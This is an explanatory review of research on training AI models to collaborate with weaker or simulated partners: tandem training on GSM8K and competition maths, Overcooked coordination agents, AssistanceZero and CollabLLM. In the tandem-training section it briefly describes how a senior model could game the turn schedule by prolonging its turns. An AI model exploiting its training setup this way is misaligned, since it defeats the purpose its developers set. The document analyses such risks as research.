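### Why accuracy fell

According to the paper's abstract, tandem training keeps accuracy high. As evidence, West and colleagues cite the result after 20 updates, when the senior retained 85% of its original accuracy and scored 38% higher than the junior in relative terms. In absolute terms, the senior had lost 6 of the 15 percentage points that originally separated it from the junior.

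The twentieth update was also a favourable point to measure. With further training, accuracy settled at around 30%, so the senior had lost 9 of the 15 points. The researchers could tell that the twentieth update was a good place to stop because they knew which notation to look for. A developer who doesn't know how the senior and junior differ couldn't choose the stopping point this way.

West and colleagues suspect that the senior gradually adapted to easier problems. Suppose half of the problems are easy, and the pair solves 80% of those but only 20% of the hard ones. The update uses only successful solutions, so four out of five solutions the senior learns from are to easy problems. The test set still has the original mix of easy and hard problems, and accuracy on it falls.

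The control supports part of this explanation. When the senior trained alone, its accuracy also fell, from 40% to 34%, so most of the decline seems to come from the training algorithm and not from the handoffs. But the senior lost about 9 points in tandem training, about 3 more than in the control. That difference could come from working with the junior or from chance, since with 1,319 test problems each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The control also doesn't show that easy problems caused the decline, because any other flaw in the algorithm would have affected both runs too.

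In a follow-up experiment, described in the paper's appendix, the researchers changed the update in two ways. The new version changes the senior so as to increase

Σ w · m · log p

where the sum runs over every token in every rollout, and p is the probability that the senior gives to the token. The weight w is 1 if the rollout's final answer is correct and c if it is wrong. The weight m is 1 if the senior wrote the token and j if the junior did. The main experiments correspond to c = 0 and j = 1. A negative c makes the tokens of failed rollouts less probable, so that the senior also learns from failure, and a j below 1 makes it learn less from the junior's words.

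To choose c and j, West and colleagues trained on 90% of the training problems and measured how well the senior and junior together solved the other 10%. They didn't look at the notation or the senior's language while choosing, because in practice nobody would know what to look for. They chose c = −0.5 and j = 0.2 for the English junior, and c = −0.3 and j = 0.35 for the French junior. They then tested the resulting seniors alone.

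| Training of the GSM8K specialist | Special notation at the end | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| English junior, main version | 0% | about 30% |
| No junior (control) | 99% | 34% |
| English junior, revised version | gone | about 40% |
| French junior, main version | 0% | 22–24% |
| French junior, revised version | gone | above 30% |

With the English junior, the revised version removed the notation without visibly reducing accuracy, so giving up the notation was not what caused the loss in the main experiment. It is less clear which change helped, because the revised versions altered both weights at once. Learning from failures should help if the senior had drifted towards easy problems, while reducing the weight of the junior's words should help if the senior had been picking up the junior's poorer arithmetic.

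### Handoffs or imitation

In the lettuce example, the junior wrote the plain 14 in the successful rollout, and the main version of the update then trained the senior to write what the junior had written. This raises a doubt about the main result. The senior may have dropped the notation because it made the pair fail, which is how tandem training is supposed to work, or because about half of the text it learned from came from a model that never used the notation.

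A simplified calculation shows that imitation alone could nearly eliminate the senior's use of the notation. Suppose the notation doesn't affect whether a rollout succeeds, and the senior uses it with probability q wherever it could appear. The junior writes half of these words and never uses the notation, so it appears in successful rollouts at a rate of q/2. A senior that learned to match those rollouts would halve its use of the notation. Repeating the process with new rollouts would halve it again, and seven halvings would take it from 99% to under 1%. The control without a junior doesn't show whether imitation alone was enough, because it removed both the handoffs and the junior's text.

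The revised version provides a better test, since it gives the junior's words less weight. In the same calculation, matching the weighted text would reduce the senior's use of the notation from q to q/(1 + j). With j = 0.2, each round would remove only a sixth of it instead of half. The penalty for failures weakens imitation further, because it pushes the senior away from the junior's words in the rollouts that fail. If half of the rollouts succeed, the average weight on a junior's word is

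0.2 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05

compared with 0.5 in the main version. If only a third succeed, the two effects cancel and there is no net imitation at all.

The notation disappeared anyway, which makes it less likely that imitation explains the whole effect but doesn't rule that out. Both revised versions keep j above zero, and even weak imitation would eventually remove the notation if it always pushed in the same direction. Setting j to zero with the same models and checking whether the notation still disappears would settle the question. Fine-tuning the senior on correct solutions that the junior wrote alone would also be a useful comparison, because it would provide imitation without handoffs.

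The senior switched to English before adopting the junior's language, which is some evidence that success matters, because a senior that merely copied the junior's usual style would have moved directly to the junior's language. However, the junior was also writing English in the rollouts that had switched, so the senior could have copied English from the junior in those rollouts.

Jiao and colleagues later left the junior's tokens out of the update, and their senior still became better at working with its junior. Handoffs can therefore have an effect without imitation. But their senior and junior began as identical copies with no special notation to remove, so the result doesn't show how much imitation contributed in the experiments with Llama 2.

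Imitating a weaker model can help, provided that training selects what to imitate. *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026) describes the reverse of Jiao and colleagues' method. A frozen weaker model inserts short passages into a solution, the stronger model completes the reasoning, and training updates the stronger model only on the inserted tokens. This is meant to show the stronger model steps it might not have tried, so that it solves more problems alone. In tandem training, the weaker model's words could bring a similar benefit, but they make it harder to tell whether the stronger model has learned to accommodate its partner or only to sound like it.

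### A habit that was easy to drop

GSM8K suited a first experiment because a program can detect the notation exactly, but the notation is an artificial form of unclear writing. The senior learned it from the dataset's solutions and already had an alternative, because both models came from Llama-2-7b, which could write plain arithmetic. The follow-up showed that the senior didn't need angle brackets to be accurate. A model that proves a theorem with generating functions, however, might not know a simpler proof. Training could then push it to find one, to explain the difficult proof in smaller steps, or to give up on the theorem, and the GSM8K results don't show which of these would happen.

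West and colleagues also measured intelligibility indirectly. They define it by whether a junior can continue the senior's work, but in their main tests the senior worked alone, and they recorded its accuracy, notation and language. They measured the pair's accuracy only in the follow-up, to choose c and j. Less special notation is a reasonable sign that a junior could continue the text more easily, but a senior could drop the notation and still skip steps the junior needs.

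West and colleagues describe their work as limited in scope. They used one simple training algorithm and one benchmark, whose problems usually take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. The models were small, and Llama 2 was already two years old when the paper appeared. The fine-tuned senior had also seen the training problems with their solutions before tandem training began, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a senior can learn new skills while it adapts to a partner. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens for the program to combine their proposals, but the researchers expect this restriction to be easy to remove.

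## Tandem training on competition mathematics

In June 2026, Jiao and colleagues extended tandem training from West and colleagues' small experiments to a setup closer to how developers now train reasoning models. They used competition problems with long solutions, the GRPO training algorithm, and a newer open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They wanted to know whether a senior trained in tandem would become as good at maths as one trained alone and also work better with its junior.

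### Two models that start out identical

The senior and junior models both begin as copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training changes only the senior, so the gap in ability develops during training. At first, handoffs don't lower the reward, because the two models are equally good. They begin to lower it only when the senior develops habits or methods that the junior can't continue.

This design avoids a complication in West and colleagues' experiments, where the models already differed in skill or language before tandem training began. But it is a narrower test, because it only shows whether a model can stay compatible with its own earlier version, which shares its vocabulary and style, and not whether it can adapt to an unfamiliar model.

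### Updating the senior on its own tokens

Each joint rollout earns a single reward of 1 or 0, whichever model wrote the final answer, and GRPO turns the rewards of eight rollouts for the same problem into advantages, A. Leaving out clipping, training adjusts the senior to minimise

L = −E[ Σ m_t · A · log π(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

where E is the average over rollouts, x is the problem, y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is all the text before it, and π is the senior's probability for that token. The mask m_t is 1 if the senior wrote the token and 0 if the junior did. If the senior wrote everything, this would be the ordinary GRPO objective.

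The junior's tokens drop out for a mathematical reason. The probability of a joint rollout is the product of the probabilities of the coin flips, of the senior's tokens and of the junior's tokens. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the senior's terms depend on the senior's parameters. The gradient of the pair's average reward r is therefore

∇E[r] = E[ r · Σ m_t · ∇log π(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

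The masked objective follows this gradient, apart from GRPO's scaling and clipping. Training on the junior's tokens as well, as West and colleagues did, adds a separate pressure to imitate the junior.

The junior's tokens still affect the reward. In the sum-to-100 example, a model working alone learned nothing when all eight of its solutions were correct, four with generating functions and four by induction. If it instead shares the writing with a junior that loses track of the argument in three of the four generating-function solutions, five of the eight rollouts succeed. Each success then has an advantage of about 0.77 and each failure about −1.29. The advantages total −3.10 for generating functions and +3.10 for induction, so the update favours induction. The signal is crude because a careless slip by the junior that no wording could have prevented also makes the senior's tokens in that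 rollout less probable.

### How a senior could hold on to its turn

Jiao and colleagues keep the original method's word-level coin flips. Longer turns would look more like real collaboration, but the researchers argue that the senior could learn to prolong them.

Jiao and colleagues use single words as turns. They argue that these are the longest turns the senior can't easily stretch, because fluent English needs spaces. If control could change only at the end of a sentence, the senior could keep it by joining its steps with semicolons. GRPO would reinforce this, because rollouts in which the senior keeps control succeed more often once it is better than the junior. Training would then turn back into ordinary GRPO. Paragraph-level turns have the same weakness. Switching after every token would close the loophole, but control would often change in the middle of a word. Jiao and colleagues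 don't compare training runs with different turn lengths.

Word-level turns leave a smaller loophole, because formulas and code can run for many tokens without a space. The program therefore flips the coin again after more than 32 tokens without a word boundary. In early rollouts, this limit was enough to stop one model from monopolising the writing.

A senior could still lengthen its turns a little by writing in dense notation. In an earlier version of the paper, the tandem senior overused some compact notation, such as "dom" for the domain of a function, which appeared 103 times in its solutions, 8 times in the GRPO senior's and never in the junior's. Such small counts don't show that the senior was gaming the schedule. Tracking the share of each rollout that the senior wrote during training would be a better check.

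### Scores alone and with the junior

The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems with answers a program can check. For comparison, Jiao and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO on the same problems with the same settings. They tested both seniors on recent problems from two American competitions, AMC (121 problems) and AIME (90), and on Minerva Math (272) and OlympiadBench.

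In the handoff tests, the senior and the junior swapped at every blank line, so each wrote one step of reasoning at a time. The senior had not been trained on this schedule, which makes a good result more persuasive. It also couldn't learn to avoid blank lines, because testing doesn't update the model.

The table gives pass@4 in per cent, averaged over the four test sets. The last column is the junior's average cross-entropy on the senior's solo reasoning, where a lower value means the junior finds the reasoning more predictable.

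| How the senior was trained | Alone | With the junior | Share of solo score kept | Junior's cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best checkpoint (step 200) | 55.56 | 52.40 | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, step 120 | 53.14 | 50.60 | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| GRPO with a weak KL penalty | 55.24 | 52.09 | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 50.15 | 49.15 | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem, best checkpoint (step 120) | 54.85 | 54.74 | 99.8% | 0.118 |

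Working alone, the tandem senior did about as well as the GRPO senior, and both beat the original model on every test set. Sharing the work with the junior lowered the GRPO senior's score by 3.2 points and the tandem senior's by only 0.1. The tandem senior's team scored higher than the GRPO senior's team on all four test sets. Its lead was widest on AIME, at 6.6 points when each team had eight attempts.

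The 99.8% retention figure slightly overstates the benefit, because the tandem senior also had a lower solo score than the GRPO senior. Its team scored 54.74%, which is 98.5% of the GRPO senior's solo score. The 2.3-point lead in team score is a more direct measure of what tandem training added.

### How certain the lead is

Each score has a standard error of about two points, so a 2.3-point lead is not convincing by itself. But most of this error comes from the choice of test problems, and both seniors faced the same ones. A harder set would lower both scores and leave the difference much the same. A paired test removes this shared variation by comparing the seniors problem by problem. Jiao and colleagues include paired t-tests in an appendix for AMC, AIME and Minerva, but not for OlympiadBench.

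Paired tests don't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. Even two GRPO runs with different random seeds would produce seniors that differ somewhat as partners, and the comparison uses only one selected checkpoint from each method. The average gives each test set equal weight, so one AIME problem counts three times as much as one from Minerva. On AIME, a difference of 6.6 points is about six problems.

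The choice of checkpoints may have favoured tandem training. Jiao and colleagues picked the tandem checkpoint that did best with the junior on validation problems, and the GRPO checkpoint that did best alone. That is reasonable if each method should be optimised for its own goal, but an earlier GRPO checkpoint might have worked better with the junior than the one they chose.

They partly address this by also testing GRPO at step 120, the step the tandem checkpoint came from. There, the GRPO senior retained 95.2% of its solo score, and its team scored 50.60%, 4.1 points below the tandem team. Shorter training therefore doesn't explain the tandem senior's success with handoffs. This comparison and the lead on all four test sets are more consistent evidence than the size of the average lead.

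It is less clear what the senior learned. It may have learned to write steps that the junior can continue. But tandem training also gave it long practice reading text that the junior had partly written, which the GRPO senior never had. It may therefore just have become better at continuing the junior's work and repairing mistakes. In the handoff tests the senior regains control after every step, so either skill would raise the score.

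### What the junior can predict

Jiao and colleagues also measured how well the junior could predict the senior's writing. On average, the junior's cross-entropy was 0.118 on the tandem senior's reasoning and 0.129 on the GRPO senior's, a reduction of 8.6%. This means the junior assigned the tandem senior's tokens a geometric mean probability of about 89%, compared with 88% for the GRPO senior's. The reduction reached 17% on Minerva, but there was none on AIME, where the handoff advantage was greatest. Predictability therefore doesn't seem to explain why the tandem senior was a better partner.

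A second measure, overlap, adds up the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each possible next token. If the senior gives "so" 70% and "hence" 30%, while the junior gives them 90% and 10%, the overlap is 70% + 10%, or 80%. The average overlap with the junior was 97.2% for the tandem senior and 95.7% for the GRPO senior.

The tandem senior's advantage on cross-entropy grew when the researchers subtracted each senior's cross-entropy on its own text from the junior's cross-entropy on the same text. The advantage therefore does not come from writing bland text that any model could predict.

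They also compared how often each model used each token overall, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The tandem senior's divergence from the junior was 37% lower than the GRPO senior's. The GRPO senior had started adding extra headings, bold labels and horizontal rules to its solutions, whereas the tandem senior overused phrases that connect one step to the next. A connecting phrase is plausibly more useful than a heading to a junior about to write the next step. However, the divergence doesn't take word order into account.

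Jiao and colleagues add that, for 91% of the tokens whose frequency GRPO had changed most, the frequency was closer to the junior's in the tandem senior than in the GRPO-trained one. Part of this is expected from how they chose the tokens. A token chosen because its frequency was unusually high or low in one trained model will tend to have a less extreme frequency in another, even if both had the same training.

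The matched-step comparison is less favourable to tandem training here. At step 120, the junior's cross-entropy on the GRPO senior's text was 0.114, slightly lower than on the tandem senior's. Stopping GRPO early would therefore have made its text at least as predictable to the junior as the tandem senior's, though it would have lowered solo accuracy somewhat. The 37% difference in token use may also be partly due to the tandem senior's shorter training.

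### A penalty in place of the partner

Tandem training might work only because it keeps the senior close to its starting point. A KL penalty does this more directly, and the junior is the natural reference model for the penalty because it is a copy of the original model. Jiao and colleagues therefore trained two more seniors alone, using GRPO with a KL penalty towards the junior. They set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001, the default in their training recipe, for one senior and to 0.1 for the other.

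The weak penalty made almost no difference. With the strong penalty, the senior retained 98.0% of its solo score under handoffs, but only because that score had fallen to 50.15%. Its team scored 49.15%, the lowest in the table. Stopping ordinary GRPO at step 120 gave the same cross-entropy and higher solo and team scores.

These results show that not every pull towards the junior is enough. They don't rule out a well-chosen penalty, because the two coefficients tested differ by a factor of 100 and nothing between them was tried. *DeepSeekMath* uses a coefficient of 0.04, which lies between the two. Another value might not match tandem training, since the penalty depends on differences in token probabilities and not on whether the junior can finish the solution. But an intermediate value might have come closer, and a few more runs could have shown by how much.

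### The cost of a second model

Tandem training took 9.4 hours to reach its best checkpoint, and GRPO took 7.8. The difference is small only because the tandem run needed fewer steps. Each tandem step took about 4.7 minutes, twice as long as a GRPO step, so 200 tandem steps would have taken nearly 16 hours.

The extra time comes from running both models on every token. The model that isn't writing still has to process the text so that it can take over at once. A simple first implementation ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor after 512 tokens, too few for long mathematical solutions. The researchers had to build the handoffs into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models efficiently. After training, the senior takes no more compute to run alone than it did before.

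### Partners the senior had not met

A senior would be of limited use if it worked well only with an earlier version of itself. In the earlier version of the paper, which used AMC, AIME and Minerva, Jiao and colleagues also paired the trained seniors with two smaller Qwen3 models. The table shows the teams' pass@4, averaged over the three test sets, and the partner's cross-entropy on the senior's text.

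| Partner | Team score, GRPO senior | Team score, tandem senior | Cross-entropy, GRPO senior | Cross-entropy, tandem senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.9 | 48.4 | 0.493 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.8 | 50.1 | 0.435 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (training partner) | 49.3 | 52.1 | 0.132 | 0.122 |

The tandem senior was the better partner for both unfamiliar models on average, although the GRPO senior did slightly better with the 1.7-billion-parameter one on AMC. The tandem senior's text was no more predictable to them than the GRPO senior's, so its advantage in predictability did not carry over. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these results as evidence that cooperation generalises broadly. The GRPO senior also did nearly as well with the 1.7-billion-parameter partner as with the much larger one, so team scores in these tests depend only loosely on the partner's size.

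The same version includes a test in which a coin flip at each blank line decided which model wrote the next step. With eight attempts, the tandem senior led by 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 when the models took strict turns. The smaller figure is more realistic because real collaborators rarely alternate so regularly.

All the models in these experiments are from the Qwen3 family, and no people read or continued any of the solutions. West et al. and Jiao et al. both suggest training with a pool of juniors that differ in ability, style or language. This might stop the senior from adapting too closely to one partner.

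### A related experiment with longer turns

No independent group appears to have replicated these results as of early October 2026. The closest work to a follow-up is *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which instead trains a small model to improve a stronger model's reasoning. During training, Qwen3-1.7B takes turns of at most 256 tokens with a frozen copy of itself. The frozen copy writes the final answer, and the update uses only the trained model's reasoning tokens. Afterwards, a stronger model replaces the frozen copy, with no further training. The cap on turn length is another way to stop the trained model from keeping control.

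The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, in per cent, when it worked alone and with different versions of the small model.

| Qwen3-4B's partner | Maths | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 81.2 |
| Small model before training | 93.0 | 79.7 |
| Small model trained alone by reinforcement learning | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| Small model trained with its frozen copy | 96.1 | 82.8 |

In maths, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the small model's own accuracy from 81.3% to 89.8% but made it a worse partner than before training. Jiao and colleagues set out to prevent this, and training with a frozen copy avoided it. However, the best team was no better at maths than Qwen3-4B alone.

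These numbers are also less certain than Jiao and colleagues'. Liang and colleagues ran each kind of training once and sampled one answer to each of 128 questions per subject, so the difference between 96.1% and 89.8% is eight questions. They also used the same questions to choose which checkpoint to keep.

In a larger experiment on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, the researchers trained a model called Inkling-Small in the same way and paired it with models from other families. One of these, Kimi K2.6, solved 11.5 percentage points more puzzles with Inkling-Small than alone. The comparison did not include a version of Inkling-Small trained alone, so it can't show whether practice at taking turns caused the gain.

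## Training with simulated people as partners

Jiao and colleagues tested their seniors only with other language models. To find out whether people would benefit too, researchers can train an agent with a frozen model of a person, then replace the model with real people. Several groups had done this before tandem training existed, first in video games and later with chatbots.

### Learning to cook with a model of a person

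An agent trained by self-play learns by playing with copies of itself. In competitive games such as Go, this has produced agents that beat the best human players without ever training against people, because an opponent's mistakes only help the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistakes hurt both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an option that gives a reward of 8 if the partner then chooses well and 1 if the partner doesn't. Suppose another option always gives 4. With a partner who chooses well 40% of the time, the first option gives 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8 on average, so the agent should take the second. But an agent that has only played with itself will take the first, because its copies choose well.

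Carroll and colleagues tested agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. The researchers used five kitchen layouts that pose different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks keep colliding, and in another neither cook can make soup without the other.

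To model a person, the researchers used recordings of people playing together, about 16 games per kitchen. They trained a small neural network to predict a player's next action, a technique called behaviour cloning, which is also how Maia learned chess. They trained one model on half of the games and kept it fixed as the training partner, then trained a second on the other half to stand in for a person in tests.

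Reinforcement learning then trained the agent to maximise the pair's points. In most kitchens, the agent first practised with copies of itself and gradually moved to the cloned partner, because agents that started with a competent partner tended to let that partner do all the work.

In simulation, self-play agents scored very well with themselves but much worse with the stand-in for a person. The agent trained with the cloned partner did far better with the stand-in. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the clone outscored both a self-play agent and one trained in a small population of agents. It roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but smaller than in simulation.

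The result also depends on excluding 41 games, which the researchers removed because the recording was faulty or the person made no effort to cooperate, often apparently to see what would break the agent. With those games included, the lead over self-play is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Carroll and colleagues suspect that the lead shrank because people adapt. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually kept walking in one direction and colliding with people until the person gave way. A person can learn to step aside, which raises an inflexible agent's score. The cloned model never learns this, so the simulation understated how well self-play agents did with people.

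They also considered another explanation for their agent's success. Cloned players act more randomly than self-play agents, so training with one exposes the agent to more situations, which might help even if the clone did not resemble a person. They thought this explanation unlikely, but the next major study in the same game made it more plausible.

### Partners at three levels of skill

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained an agent to play Overcooked without any recordings of people. In the first stage of their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point. They kept three frozen copies of each agent, taken before training, when it had reached half of its final score, and at the end of training. In the second stage, they trained a new agent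 to score as highly as possible with partners drawn at random from these 96 copies.

A new agent can train with a group of frozen partners, which includes separately trained agents and copies of them saved earlier in training. Agents that train separately settle on different conventions, such as whether to pass each other on the left or the right, so the new agent can't rely on any one convention. The earlier copies play badly, so the new agent has to cope with unskilled partners. Since none of the partners are still learning, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

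Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the 32 finished partners to measure what the unskilled copies add. They also tried training with finished partners whose neural networks varied in size and memory. The table gives each team's average number of deliveries per game.

| Partner in the test | All three skill levels | Finished partners only | Finished partners, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
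| Model cloned from human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Dropping the less skilled copies cut the score with the cloned human by more than half. The full pool was also three times as large, but its size doesn't explain the difference. An agent trained with only 12 partners (four self-play agents, each at three skill levels) made 8.4 deliveries with the cloned human, compared with 4.7 for the agent trained with 32 finished partners.

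The results held when 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made more deliveries than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population of 32, or with a model cloned from human play. They also made more than teams with a version of the agent trained only with fully trained partners (p < 0.001 for all four comparisons). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner, although their preference for it over the agent trained with a clone was barely significant (p = 0.047).

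Training with a varied pool of artificial partners therefore worked better than training with a model of people. This suggests that some of the benefit Carroll and colleagues found came from practicing with imperfect partners of any kind. But the comparison used a single cloned partner, fitted to only half of the five recorded games per kitchen, so a better model of people might have reversed the result. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by training with a varied set of human-like partners.

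Training partners that differ only in skill don't reflect the variety in what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) reports that, in a game where players could make onion or tomato soup, a Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored a person's preference for cooking with tomatoes and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Every partner in the agent's pool had learned to maximise the same score, so the agent had never trained with one that had a different preference.

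*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners that deliberately followed different conventions. In tests with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, this agent was the only one of four to score higher on average than an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

### Helping someone build a house

Both players in Overcooked normally know the goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that has to work it out. A person builds a house in an environment based on the game Minecraft, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses a point for each wrong one. Researchers call this an assistance game, meaning that the players share a reward but only the person knows what it depends on. The person may build more slowly than the assistant, but knows something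 it needs.

There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the assistant has to infer the design from what the person does. How well it can learn to do this depends on how the simulated person behaves, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a human builder. They trained two by reinforcement learning to build houses, one with the game-playing algorithm AlphaZero. They trained three more to imitate people, using 18 recorded sessions with five participants. In half of the sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant. The last three models each used an imitation model to guide a tree search for actions that would make progress on the house.

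The table compares four of these models with real builders working alone. A lower cross-entropy means better predictions of people's actions.

| Builder | Cross-entropy | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Clone with search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
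| People | – | 42% | 95% |

The models trained by reinforcement learning build too well and in ways people don't. The clone predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate until it falls far behind real builders. Adding search makes the predictions slightly worse but brings the pace close to people's. A realistic partner therefore has to make roughly the same mistakes as a person and recover from them as a person would, which testing next-action prediction doesn't measure.

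Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight builders, then tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with clones with search generally did best, and those trained with the two reinforcement learning builders did worst. The researchers chose a clone with search as the frozen partner for their main experiments.

Standard reinforcement learning also failed to train a useful assistant. Most of an untrained assistant's guesses about the house were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each place, another predicts the person's next action, and tree search uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

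With the simulated builder, this assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant fine-tuned to imitate the experienced human helper built only 3%.

Sixteen people then built the same house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. When participants removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would remove others like them, which impressed them. The study is small, but the gap between the two AI assistants is large and in the same direction as in simulation.

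### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated people to train chatbots, and rewards each reply for how the conversation goes afterwards. Developers commonly reward a chatbot for how good each reply looks by itself, which encourages it to answer at once, even when the request is too vague to answer well.

The simulated user is GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model prompted to act as a person who wants help. For a writing task, it also gets a finished article that would satisfy the user. Its prompt tells it to start with vague requests, show limited knowledge and make occasional mistakes, such as typing "climate chnge". The model in training is Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini is probably the more capable of the two, so it is a weak partner only because its prompt tells it to act like one.

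The reward for a conversation is

R = task score − min(λ · number of tokens, 1) + engagement

The task score might be 1 if the final code works and 0 if it doesn't. The middle term penalises long conversations, with λ set to 0.0005 for coding and maths. Another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1. To evaluate one reply, the researchers continue the conversation with the simulated user three times, for up to two further turns, and average the rewards.

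Suppose a user asks for a program to split a text file into words, without saying how to treat punctuation. The model could write the program immediately or ask about punctuation first. With made-up figures, writing it immediately leads to a correct program in one of three continuations, with an average of 1,200 tokens and an engagement score of 0.5, so the reward is 1/3 − 0.6 + 0.5, or about 0.23. Asking first leads to a correct program in two of three continuations, with an average of 800 tokens and an engagement score of 0.8, so the reward is 2/3 − 0.4 + 0.8, or about 1.07. Training therefore favours asking, even though the question doesn't itself complete the task.

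Wu and colleagues trained several versions. One of the best was trained to make the higher-scoring of two replies more probable, using new conversations as the model improved. With simulated users, its success rate rose from 11.0% to 16.5% on hard maths problems and from 9.3% to 13.0% on coding. Prompting the original model to ask more questions, without further training, raised the rates to 12.5% and 11.0%. On document editing, a language model's rating of the chatbot's interactivity rose from 46 to 92 out of 100, but training had rewarded the chatbot for scoring well on a very similar rating.

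The researchers then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the prompted version or CollabLLM. Each conversation lasted at least eight turns. User satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. Among CollabLLM's users, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of the original model's users. People were judging documents they had helped to write, so these results are better evidence that the collaboration was pleasant than that the documents were good.

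CollabLLM also learned to ask some unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Some participants in the writing study complained that it asked for information they had already given. Training penalizes unnecessary questions only slightly if the simulated user always answers patiently.

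### How closely simulated users match real ones

By 2026, several groups had compared simulated users with people. The largest comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), had 451 people attempt 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves customers, and tested 31 simulators on the same benchmark. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike in style, and they lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did.

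In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users included polite expressions such as "please" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for real users. Simulated users also asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for real users. The number of turns and the length of messages were similar, so a simulator can match people on these measures and still behave differently. Prompting the simulated users to be less polite reduced some of the mismatch.

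How quickly users reveal what they want probably matters more for training than how polite they are. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes a real user who began with "tell me more flowering plants" and only gradually became more specific, whereas the simulated user stated its whole intention in the first message. *TRACER* (2026) found the same fault in simulated customers. Giving too much information at once was a reason for judging simulators based on Gemini and Doubao models non-human in 78–87% of cases, and lacking human touches such as typos and unfinished sentences was a reason in 94–99%. A 7-billion-parameter simulator trained for the task came closer to real customers on both counts.

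An assistant that practises with users who explain everything at once has little reason to learn to ask questions. If the users instead hold back information but answer every question fully, the assistant may learn to ask too many. Wu and colleagues guard against the first problem by prompting the simulated user to start vaguely, but they also prompt it to provide the necessary information when asked, so the second could still occur.

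It is hard to detect these faults by asking a language model to grade the simulator. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an automated judge gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and a reference set of human conversations 0.772. The paper attributes part of the gap to the simulated conversations being longer and warns against concluding that the simulated users were more human. In the flowering-plants example, the simulated conversation also passed as human in a blind comparison. The difference became clear only when a judge had both full conversations and information about what the real user had done.

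### People learn and frozen partners don't

A simulated user based on a language model can respond to what the assistant has just said, but it starts every conversation with the same habits. A person who uses an assistant every week learns which requests it misunderstands and rewords them. Because the simulated user doesn't learn between conversations, it can't show whether an assistant is easy to learn to work with, or give the assistant practice at adjusting to someone whose behaviour is changing.

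Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically collecting new games between people and the current agent and retraining the human model on them. The model would reflect how people respond to this agent in particular. This would require new human participants throughout training, which simulation is meant to avoid.

People also differ in how well they adapt. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people and found that the ability to work with an AI system is distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. A pool of partners that vary only in task skill, like the one in Fictitious Co-Play, would leave out this difference.

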